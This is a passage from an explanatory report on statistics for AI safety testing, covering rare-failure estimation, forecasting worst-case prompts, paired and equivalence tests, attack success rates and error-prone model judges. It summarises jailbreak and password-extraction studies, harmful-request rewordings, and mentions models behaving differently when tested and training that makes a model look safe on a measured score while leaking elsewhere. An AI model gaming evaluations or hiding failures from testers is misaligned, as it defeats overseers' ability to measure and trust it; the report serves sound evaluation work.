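Both systems failed about once in 100 runs, much more often than the leaks in the example, and the drone comparison used a million runs. In a small test of a rare failure, the bound is much weaker than the estimate. With 1,000 requests, half of them targeted, and 95% confidence, the last term of the formula alone is 1.7%, far above the 0.30% bound from a random sample of the same size with no leaks. No other formula could fully solve this problem, because 500 ordinary requests without a leak are still compatible with a leak rate of 0.6%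 among ordinary requests. A small test that uses importance sampling can therefore measure a known danger precisely, but it can't rule out unknown ones.

DNV adds that the guarantee holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the testers have described normal operation correctly. Long tasks are also mathematically harder, because when a system makes many random choices in a row, the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) warns that this product can be large even if the weight of each step is capped. For an agent that takes 20 steps, a cap of 2 per step allows a total weight of about a million, so a single run could determine the whole estimate.

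### Rare answers from language models

A language model can fail because it receives an unusual request, or because it happens to give an unusual answer to a common one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to study unusual answers. They gave five open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most probable answer, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

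To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, the researchers made an altered copy of each model that gives harmful answers more readily. They sampled from the copy and weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the copy would. This method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. With 500 answers, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

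Estimates far below that level are harder to trust, because 10,000 direct samples are too few to check them. The paper reports one probability of five in a trillion. The method also requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A company that rents its model from a developer would usually have to ask the developer to run the test.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied unusual requests instead, using models small enough to check the estimates. They fed eight kinds of random text to three models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular word or word fragment would be the model's top choice. They used about 4.3 billion runs for each model and kind of text to find the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only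 65,536 runs.

The study's importance sampling searched for inputs that favoured the rare output. Activation extrapolation instead fits a probability distribution to the numbers inside the model and calculates how much of it lies in the region that produces the rare output, so it can work without finding any input that causes the failure. The best version of activation extrapolation splits each internal state into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into over four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was the most accurate, and both methods beat random sampling.

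That ranking depended partly on the scoring. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real tester would not have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no example of the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. Activation extrapolation tended to overestimate the probabilities, most of all for the rarest outputs.

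Parulekar and Liu tried a third approach, which breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If one state in ten gets partway to the failure, and one in ten of those gets closer, six such stages give a probability of one in a million. This method did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older extrapolation method did best because it tended to overestimate. Underestimates are usually more dangerous in safety testing, so testers may reasonably prefer the less accurate method.

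### Forecasting from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from test requests to a much larger number of requests in use. A single answer shows only whether the model failed. The probability that a request produces a failure carries more information, because it can reveal that one request came a thousand times closer than another even if neither failed. The method has four steps:

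1. For each of *m* test requests, measure the elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that one answer to that request shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, *ψ*ᵢ = −ln(−ln *p*ᵢ), which rises with *p*ᵢ and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*, where *S*(*ψ*) is the share of requests that score above *ψ*.
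4. Extend the line to the score that one request in *n* exceeds, *ψ*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back to a probability, exp(−exp(−*ψ*(*n*))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many values approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of *S* is then nearly a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues had no proof that language models behave this way, so they tested it.

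Suppose the company tests 1,000 requests and finds that one in 100 has a leak probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. On the fitted line, the magnitude of ln *p* shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of requests. Here it shrinks by a quarter, so *p* rises from 0.01% to 0.1% to about 0.56%, and so on.

| Share of requests | Leak probability they exceed | Basis |
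|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1 in a million | 5.4% | forecast |

The company would probably have seen no leak if it had collected one answer per request, yet the worst of a million requests is forecast to leak about once in 20 tries. The same line gives the share of requests above any chosen leak probability. Combined with the test results, it gives the chance of at least one leak among *n* requests, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that request *i* leaks.

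### How accurate are the forecasts?

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model generate up to 100,000 requests for harmful information on each of 19 topics. They split the requests into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, used the small sets to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the large ones, and compared the forecasts with the actual maximums. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training.

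When the researchers used a test of 900 requests to make forecasts for a deployment of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were that close. The baseline, called the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many harmless requests influence the forecast as much as the few risky ones. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

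The straight-line forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average. If 72% of them were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. A company that relies on a single forecast can't tell whether that forecast is one of the large misses, and the published method doesn't include an error bar.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which testers can calculate from the model's word probabilities in one pass. A real user could get the same information in many different wordings. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled up to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term. The forecast gave advance warning in 75% of the cases where no test request had produced such answers more than half the time but a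 request in the larger set did. These larger sets had at most 10,000 requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on prompts from real chatbot users that had been marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst case for 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

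Their analysis helps explain why Jones and colleagues saw more forecasts that were too high than too low. Even if the scores follow a perfectly straight line, the usual way of fitting that line to the top ten scores makes the forecast too high on average. The forecast can still be too low if the line bends upwards beyond the test data, or if the larger set contains a rare kind of request that the test set lacks.

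Schwarzer and Niekum built an example, closely resembling the customer-service agent, in which a small test will probably miss the strongest kind of attack. A model holds a secret password, and users try to extract it. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores come only from weaker attacks.

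The researchers propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They trained it to bring its highest scores closer to the line, and blocked changes that would improve the forecast by making the model riskier. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Such training could teach a model to look safe on the measured score while failing in another way, such as revealing the password later in its reply. In a check with a 4-billion-parameter model, the original leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the trained one leaked it in none. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of training cut the error by a factor of 3.2.

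These 2026 studies used only open language models released in 2025 or earlier, with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how well either method works on the largest current models. Jones and colleagues' forecast also hasn't been tested on a real deployment of billions of requests. Their largest check of the worst request went up to 90,000 requests.

### When users differ from the test

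Jones and colleagues assume that the requests in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Importance sampling allows the distributions to differ, but testers must know by how much to calculate the weights. Neither method works if the model detects tests and behaves differently in them, even if the requests match.

Some mismatch is tolerable if it has a known limit. If no request is more than *K* times as likely in use as in the population the testers assumed, then

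failure rate in use ≤ *K* × failure rate in the assumed population.

If the failure rate in the assumed population is one in a million and *K* is 1,000, the rate in use is therefore at most 0.1%. This is one reason to estimate probabilities that seem too small to matter. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing a population broad enough to give every possible input at least a small probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it.

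Without a known limit, even a small mismatch between test and real requests can spoil a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most extreme scores, once the number of requests is large enough. When they drew the password game's test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and its deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The company therefore learns little about its forecast by checking that typical test requests look like typical real ones.

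An attacker can make *K* enormous. Suppose an odd phrasing occurs once in ten million ordinary requests and makes the agent leak half the time. It causes one leak per 20 million requests, so its contribution to a correct forecast would be negligible. If someone posts the phrasing online and 1,000 of the next million requests use it, the phrasing will be 10,000 times as common and the same agent will leak about 500 times.

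Finding such a phrasing may take little skill. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get round the safety training. For one request, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from less than one in a million to 19%. The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to accurately predict the worst cases among the other 70%. That was a fairly easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups.

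A forecast can cover attackers who only try more often. One model, under fixed instructions, wrote the requests that Jones and colleagues used to try to extract harmful information. The forecast for 90,000 requests therefore describes the best attempt of an attacker who keeps using that approach. An attacker who learns from each refusal moves to requests with higher elicitation probabilities, and a line fitted to the early attempts no longer applies. Jones and colleagues leave this case to later work. They suggest updating the forecast with live traffic, which would help when behaviour shifts gradually but could come too late for a new attack that spreads within hours.

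Testers can also search for the worst requests directly, as an attacker would. Jones and colleagues caution that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use, and can miss others if testers look in the wrong place. But when attackers adapt, a request's rarity in ordinary use offers little protection, and the company needs to know how much effort it takes to find a request that works.

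## How can one tell whether one system is safer than another?

Suppose the company updates its customer-service agent. The old version leaks on 2% of requests and the new one on 1%. Both would fail a limit of 0.5%, but the update prevents about 10,000 leaks per million requests. But the company sees only test results, and it must test each version on about 2,300 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

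### Sample size and overlapping intervals

If each version gets its own *n* requests, the variances of the two observed leak rates add up, and the standard error of their difference is

SE = √( [ *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ) + *p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ) ] / *n* ).

A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true one, so it has an 80% chance of clearing that threshold only if the true gap is another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.80 in all. Setting the gap of 0.01 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

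*n* = 2.80² × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300.

With 1,000 requests per version, the company would miss the improvement more than half the time. If the leak rates were 0.2% and 0.1%, it would need about 23,500 requests per version, because halving an already low leak rate changes the number of leaks very little.

People often compare two systems by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, which is too strict a test. Suppose the old version leaks 40 times in 2,300 requests and the new one leaks 23 times in the same number. The Wilson intervals are 1.28% to 2.36% and 0.67% to 1.50%. They overlap, yet a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03.

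Two 95% intervals don't overlap only when the gap between the estimates exceeds 1.96 times the sum of their standard errors. The standard error of the difference is smaller than that sum, because the two estimates are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. When the standard errors are equal, the gap needed to separate the intervals is 41% larger than the gap needed for a significant difference at the 5% level. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlap came closest to matching a test at the 5% level. Greenland and colleagues give two shortcuts that work for 95% intervals. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the intervals don't overlap, and it isn't if one interval contains the other system's estimate. Neither shortcut applies in the example, so the company has to test the difference directly.

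### Running both versions on the same requests

The company can get more from its requests by giving each one to both versions. Some requests are harder than others, and with separate samples one version may simply draw more of the hard ones. Miller recommends computing the difference in score on each item and then the standard error of those differences. This is equivalent to

SE(paired) = √( SEₐ² + SEᵦ² − 2*r* SEₐ SEᵦ ),

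where *r* is the correlation between the two systems' scores across items. The more they agree on which items are hard, the smaller the error becomes.

Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 requests, with these results:

| | New version leaks | New version is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version leaks | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Old version is safe | 2 | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

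The correlation is 0.56, which cuts the standard error of the difference from 0.54 to 0.37 percentage points. The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.3 to 1.7 points. Someone who had only the totals, 20 leaks and 10, would have to treat the samples as independent and get an interval of −0.1 to 2.1 points, which includes zero.

For yes-or-no results, McNemar's test from 1947 does the same job. The 986 requests on which the versions agree carry no information about which is safer. If the versions were equally safe, each of the other 14 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. With *b* requests on which only the old version leaked and *c* on which only the new one did, the test statistic is

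*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) = 10/√14 = 2.67,

and the p-value is 0.8%. The exact version of the test uses the coin tosses directly. Fourteen fair coins split at least as unevenly as 12 to 2 with a probability of 1.3%.

Statisticians disagree about which version of the test to use. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared them in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test was so strict that its false-alarm rate never reached 4%, so it missed real differences. The formula above had a false-alarm rate over 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The paper recommends either that formula or the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the exact observed split from the two-sided exact p-value. The mid-*p* version's false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and for the agent it gives a p-value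 of 0.7%. The choice of version can matter when few items change. In a medical study of 21 children that the paper reanalysed, the formula gave a p-value of 3.4% and the exact test gave 7.0%.

Pairing also reduces the number of requests the company needs. If the versions behave as in the table, giving both the same 1,090 or so requests is enough for 80% power. If the update had only removed leaks, about 780 would be enough. If the two versions leaked on unrelated requests, the company would again need 2,300. Wang's rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models, is that the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score, so pairing roughly halves the sample needed. On the programming test HumanEval, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 if testers also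 average several replies per question.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, applied the exact test to models that engineers had compressed to make them cheaper to run. Rerunning the unchanged model Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions changed its score on 1.3% of them but moved its accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Two of the compressed versions each changed about 9% of the scores. One lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, with a p-value of 0.002%, while the other showed no loss. Judging the models by the number of changed scores would have marked both as worse, so the comparison should rest on whether more answers changed for the worse than for the better.

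Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping the items on which the original model's score never varies, since these rarely help to detect a decline. Doing so nearly halved the size of one of their tests and kept 86% of the changes in score for one compressed model. Dropping these items is riskier in a safety test, because a new kind of failure would show up on requests that the old version always handled safely.

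### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equally safe

The company's next update is meant only to save money, and the company wants to show that it has not made the agent more dangerous. It runs 300 requests on each version and finds three leaks from the current version and six from the cheaper one. The p-value is 31%, so the company announces no significant difference. But the 95% interval for the change in the leak rate runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.9. A test of this size would miss a doubling of the leak rate from 1% to 2% about 83% of the time, and a smaller test would miss it more often.

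An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the company chooses a margin, the largest difference it considers unimportant, such as 0.5 percentage points. It then tries to reject two null hypotheses:

- The cheaper version's leak rate is at least 0.5 points higher.
- The cheaper version's leak rate is at least 0.5 points lower.

The company runs a one-sided test of each hypothesis at the 5% level and declares the versions equivalent if it rejects both. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, because a 90% interval leaves 5% beyond each end. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still only 5%, since the true difference cannot lie beyond both ends of the margin at once.

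Significance and equivalence can occur in any combination, as these invented results for a margin of ±0.5 points show:

| Change in leak rate (points) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.78 to 0.78 | −0.66 to 0.66 | no | no |
| +0.1 | −0.19 to 0.39 | −0.15 to 0.35 | no | yes |
| +0.2 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.33 | yes | yes |
| +1.0 | 0.27 to 1.73 | 0.39 to 1.61 | yes | no |

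In the top row, the company observed no change but still can't claim that the versions are equivalent, because its test was too small. If both versions leak on 1% of requests, the company needs a separate set of about 6,800 requests for each version to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If it gives both versions the same requests and their results differ on only 0.6% of them, about 2,060 requests are enough. A company that cares only about whether the agent got worse can drop the second hypothesis, which reduces the 6,800 to about 4,900.

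Setting the margin means judging what consequences are tolerable. A margin of half a point, for example, allows up to 5,000 extra leaks per million requests. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of ten points to compare models' scores in the two languages. Twelve models passed, although four of them showed a statistically significant gap of up to 4.8 points. Ten points may be reasonable for puzzles, but with enough data the same margin would make an agent that leaks on 1% of requests "equivalent" to one that leaks on 10%. Like the limit for a single system, the margin has to be set before the results are known.

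Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, fixed the equivalence margin beforehand at 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale. Another language model rated the answers to 220 prompts. A model compressed to 4 bits per weight was equivalent to the original, but a version compressed to 3 bits lost 1.1 points on multi-step mathematics. Kaplan also tested a speed-up method that provably leaves the distribution of the model's answers unchanged. On one of the two models tested, this version still scored 0.14 points lower, with a 95% interval of −0.27 to −0.01. A significance test alone would have flagged this difference, which should not exist, but the equivalence test correctly classed it as negligible.

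### Measuring a change of disposition

When a company trains a model further on its own data, the model may behave differently on unrelated questions. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapted the quality instrument to detect such changes. The main measure, self-interest, is how often a model declines options that would expand its resources or influence beyond what its task needs. The measure uses 30 questions, each in six wordings, and the confidence intervals treat the six wordings of each question as a cluster.

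Before relying on the instrument, Kaplan had each model answer everything twice, so any difference between its two sets of answers had to be noise. For self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in two of 40 such comparisons, as expected by chance. Kaplan then tested the instrument on changes of known origin, created by training two small open models on 6,000 medical questions with a chosen share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan compared each model with the same model trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of further training.

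One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At a harmful share of 75%, the 90% interval with reasoning on was −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the model would pass an equivalence test with a margin of three points. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse. Equivalence therefore applies only to the settings tested, and a customer who turns reasoning off to save money gets a model the test did not cover. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

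A test can also miss a real change, as the 25% row shows. With reasoning off, the 90% interval ran from −9.2 to +0.3 points, so the test detected no change, but the model could have become nine points worse. For each comparison, Kaplan reports the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time. It was roughly 3 to 11 points for the self-interest questions and a similar set about accepting human oversight, and 11 to 23 points for a set of 35 harmful requests. Many published changes are far smaller. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

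These equivalence results are weaker than those of the earlier instrument because Kaplan did not fix a margin in advance. The five-point reference margin came from planning the experiments, and Kaplan computed the bounds after the measurements. The models compared in the reasoning-on results also ran on different servers, and the unmodified model's score varied by up to about three points between servers, so a bound of three points is too tight.

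Kaplan argues that the model scoring the answers need not be very accurate, because its errors cancel if they are the same before and after the change. Comparing a model with itself can't confirm that they are the same. Two sets of answers from one model have the same style and lead to the same scoring errors, but further training may change the style as well as the behaviour, and so may change the errors.

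### When attack success rates can be compared

The scorer's errors are one of several obstacles to comparing attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave that succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two rates is meaningful only if the quantities behind them are comparable and each published rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. A larger sample cannot fix a breach of the first condition, which they liken to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

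Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study of two methods for getting harmful answers out of the model Llama 2 13B Chat. One method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the other on 31%. But the first method generated 392 answers to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most harmful, while the second generated only one. At a 1% chance per answer, 392 tries produce at least one success 98% of the time. They also gave another study's harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, using no attack technique and generating 50 answers to each request at a high temperature. At least one answer was harmful for 83% of the requests. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

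The customer-service agent's attack success rate can change just as much with no change to the agent. Suppose attackers try to get data about particular customers, and each customer is one target. Under a strict rule, only the disclosure of a full account record counts as a success. One try then succeeds with a probability of 20% for a tenth of the targets, 2% for another four-tenths, and 0% for the rest. Under a looser rule, any personal detail counts, and the probabilities are 40%, 6% and 1%. The share of targets for which at least one try succeeds is then as follows:

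| Tries per target | Full record disclosed | Any personal detail disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 16% | 33% |
| 100 | 45% | 82% |

Every figure describes the same agent. A competitor could correctly publish the 2.8% for its own product and the 82% for this one.

Which of two agents is safer can depend on how many times attackers can try. If one agent always leaks for 5% of targets and never for the others, its leak rate is 5% however often attackers try. If another agent has a 1% chance of leaking on each try for every target, it looks five times safer after one try, but after 100 tries it has leaked for about 63% of targets.

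The second condition can fail through the requests or the scoring. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the study of 17 attacks. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A system that answers the harmless ones gets a worse score without being less safe. They also show how a judge's errors can create a measured difference between two equally vulnerable systems. Suppose attacks on both succeed half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. If it tends to miss harmful answers from one system and to flag harmless ones from the other, the measured success rates can be 46% and 60%.

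Testers can still make a fair comparison by running it themselves. They can use the same targets, number of tries and scoring rule for both systems, check the judge separately on each system's answers, and apply McNemar's test to the results paired by target. If they keep the result of every try, they can also report the rates for one, ten and a hundred tries and show whether the ranking changes.

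Published rates are much harder to convert from one number of tries to another. An average of 2.8% for one try is compatible with anything from 2.8% to 94% for a hundred tries, depending on whether the successes cluster on a few targets or spread evenly over all of them. Systems given different numbers of tries can still be compared if the one given more tries has the lower rate, because more tries can only raise a system's rate. If one system's rate after 100 tries is below another's after a single try, the first is safer at both numbers of tries, apart from sampling error. This requires that both systems were tested on the same targets and scored with equal accuracy.

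## What happens to the error bars when a language model does the scoring?

A company that tests its customer-service agent on 10,000 requests can hardly pay people to read every reply, so it will probably have another language model, called a judge, look for leaks. The judge misses some real leaks and flags some harmless replies. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real leaks that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. If *p* is the agent's true leak rate, the judge will on average flag

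flagged rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *p*.

Testing more requests narrows the confidence interval around the flagged rate, but does not bring the flagged rate any closer to *p*.

### How far the flagged rate can stray

Suppose the judge catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies.

| True leak rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real leaks |
|---|---|---|
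| 0% | 2.00% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.09% | 4% |
| 1% | 2.88% | 31% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 90% |
| 50% | 46% | 98% |

With this judge, a 1% limit on the leak rate becomes a 2.88% limit on the flagged rate. An agent that never leaks still has a flagged rate of 2%, only 0.88 percentage points below that limit. The judge overestimates leak rates below 16.7% and underestimates those above it.

Judges in actual use can be much worse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how well language models resist prompts written to get round their safety training. Its judge, a group of models that vote, misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones as hazardous. If those rates held for every system, a system that never gave a hazardous response would still have 37.9% of its responses flagged. The benchmark's developers warn against reading the scores as precise rates. They instead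 grade each system against a fixed reference scored by the same judge, which helps only if the judge has the same error rates on both.

### Correcting the flagged rate

Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*p* = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the judge flags 244 of 10,000 replies, the estimated leak rate is (2.44 − 2) / 0.88 = 0.5%.

The correction requires the judge's error rates, which the company can learn only by having people label some replies. With 1,000 harmless replies, the standard error of the FPR is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. This is half the gap between a flawless agent and one at the 1% limit. A flawless agent will appear to leak on 0.5% of requests if the estimated FPR is one standard error too low, and so will an agent at the limit if the estimate is one standard error too high.

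The difficulty grows quickly as failures become rarer. With a limit of 0.1%, the gap shrinks to 0.088 points, and the company would need about 100,000 harmless replies with human labels to reduce the standard error to half that gap. Without a judge, the company could certify the agent if people checked 2,995 replies and found no leak. For rare failures, the correction can therefore require far more human work than it saves.

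It makes more sense to have people check only the replies the judge flags. If the agent leaks on 0.1% of requests, the judge flags about 209 of 10,000 replies, and nine of them are real leaks. Dividing nine by the TPR of 0.9 gives the correct total of ten leaks, and the FPR no longer matters. If people find no real leaks among the flagged replies, the 95% upper bound is about 3/(0.9 × 10,000), or 0.033%.

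That bound still depends on the TPR, and measuring the TPR requires a collection of real leaks, which are rare when the agent is good. The company could plant some, but planted leaks may be easier for the judge to detect than real ones.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that missed most defects in conversations with agents that carry out transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch, so the correction had nothing to scale up. In the paper's illustrative calculation, even a flagged rate of 10% would mean that between 29% and 56% of the conversations had a defect. The paper concludes that a flagged rate near zero is not informative about the true rate. This is right when nobody knows the TPR. But if testers know that the judge catches at least one leak in five, 1,000 replies without a flag still give an upper bound of 1.5% on the leak rate, compared with 0.3% if the judge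 caught every leak.

### Certifying a system with an imperfect judge

Feng and colleagues build the judge's errors, and the uncertainty about them, into the test of a system against a limit. Their procedure has four steps:

1. People label a small sample of outputs, the calibration set, and the judge labels the same outputs.
2. The testers compare the two sets of labels to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR.
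3. They convert the limit *α* into a limit on the flagged rate, *α*′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × *α*, and lower it by a safety margin to get the threshold *c*.
4. The judge alone labels a much larger sample, and the testers certify the system if the flagged rate is below *c*.

For a 5% risk of false certification, the threshold is

*c* = *α*′ − 1.645 × √[ *α*′(1 − *α*′)/*n* + *α*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ + (1 − *α*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ ].

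Here *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge labels, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless outputs in the calibration set. The first term under the root comes from sampling only *n* outputs. The other two come from uncertainty about the TPR and FPR, and they remain no matter how many outputs the judge labels.

Suppose the company uses the judge from the example on 10,000 replies, with a calibration set of 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful replies. The 1% limit on leaks corresponds to a flagged rate of 2.88%, and the safety margin lowers the threshold to about 2.11%. A flawless agent has an average flagged rate of 2%, so it barely passes. The next table compares this test with two others. One assumes the company knows the judge's error rates exactly. In the other, people label 1,100 of the agent's own replies without the judge, and the agent passes with up to five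 leaks.

| Test against a 1% limit | Flawless agent passes | Agent with a 0.5% leak rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, error rates known exactly | almost always | 86% |
| Judge, error rates estimated | 60% | 20% |
| People only, 1,100 replies | always | 53% |

Feng and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the oracle gap. They prove that, when the judge labels a large sample, a test with estimated error rates always has less power than one with known rates. The gap can be closed only with a larger calibration set or reliable outside knowledge of the judge, not by having the judge label more replies.

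They also derive when the judge is worth using at all. For large samples, and with the same number of human labels, their test has more power than human labels alone only if

(TPR − FPR)² > [ *α*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*p* + (1 − *α*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − *p*) ] / [ *p*(1 − *p*) ].

For a limit of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 4.2, so the company should not use the judge. The judge would help only if its FPR were below about 0.2%. For a limit of 25% and a true rate of 20%, the right side falls to 0.26, so the same judge helps. Feng and colleagues used a limit of 25% in their main simulation, where failures are common enough for a judge to help.

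The stated 5% risk of false certification is also less reliable when failures are rare. The theorem behind it allows an extra error that shrinks only with the square roots of the three sample sizes. If the leak rate is 0.5%, a random calibration sample of 1,000 replies contains only about five leaks. Feng and colleagues suggest using exact binomial bounds when failures are this rare. They add that testers who try several judges must choose one on separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the calibration set raises the risk of false certification.

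### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine human and judge labels, and it doesn't require estimating the judge's TPR and FPR. It measures how much the judge's flagged rate differs from the human rate on the calibration set, then subtracts that difference from the judge's flagged rate in the large sample. Suppose people and the judge both label 1,000 randomly chosen replies. The people find five leaks and the judge flags 24, so the judge's rate is 1.9 percentage points too high. If the judge flags 2.44% of the other 10,000 replies, the estimate is 2.44 − 1.9 = 0.54%.

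A refinement called PPI++ lets the testers decide how much to rely on the judge:

*p̂* = human rate + *λ* × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the calibration set).

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the original method, and setting *λ* = 0 ignores the judge. Testers estimate the best *λ* from the data, and it depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that in large samples the original method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. With the best *λ*, PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be for pass-or-fail scores.

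Their formulas give the following standard errors, in percentage points, for the judge in the example when people label 1,000 random replies and the judge labels 10,000 more.

| Method | True rate 0.5% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.22 | 1.45 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| PPI++ with the best *λ* | 0.21 | 0.76 |

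The judge's labels nearly halve the standard error when 30% of replies are leaks, but when only 0.5% are, both simpler methods more than double the standard error. PPI++ avoids this by setting *λ* to about 0.17, and the judge's 10,000 labels then reduce the standard error about as much as 170 extra human labels would.

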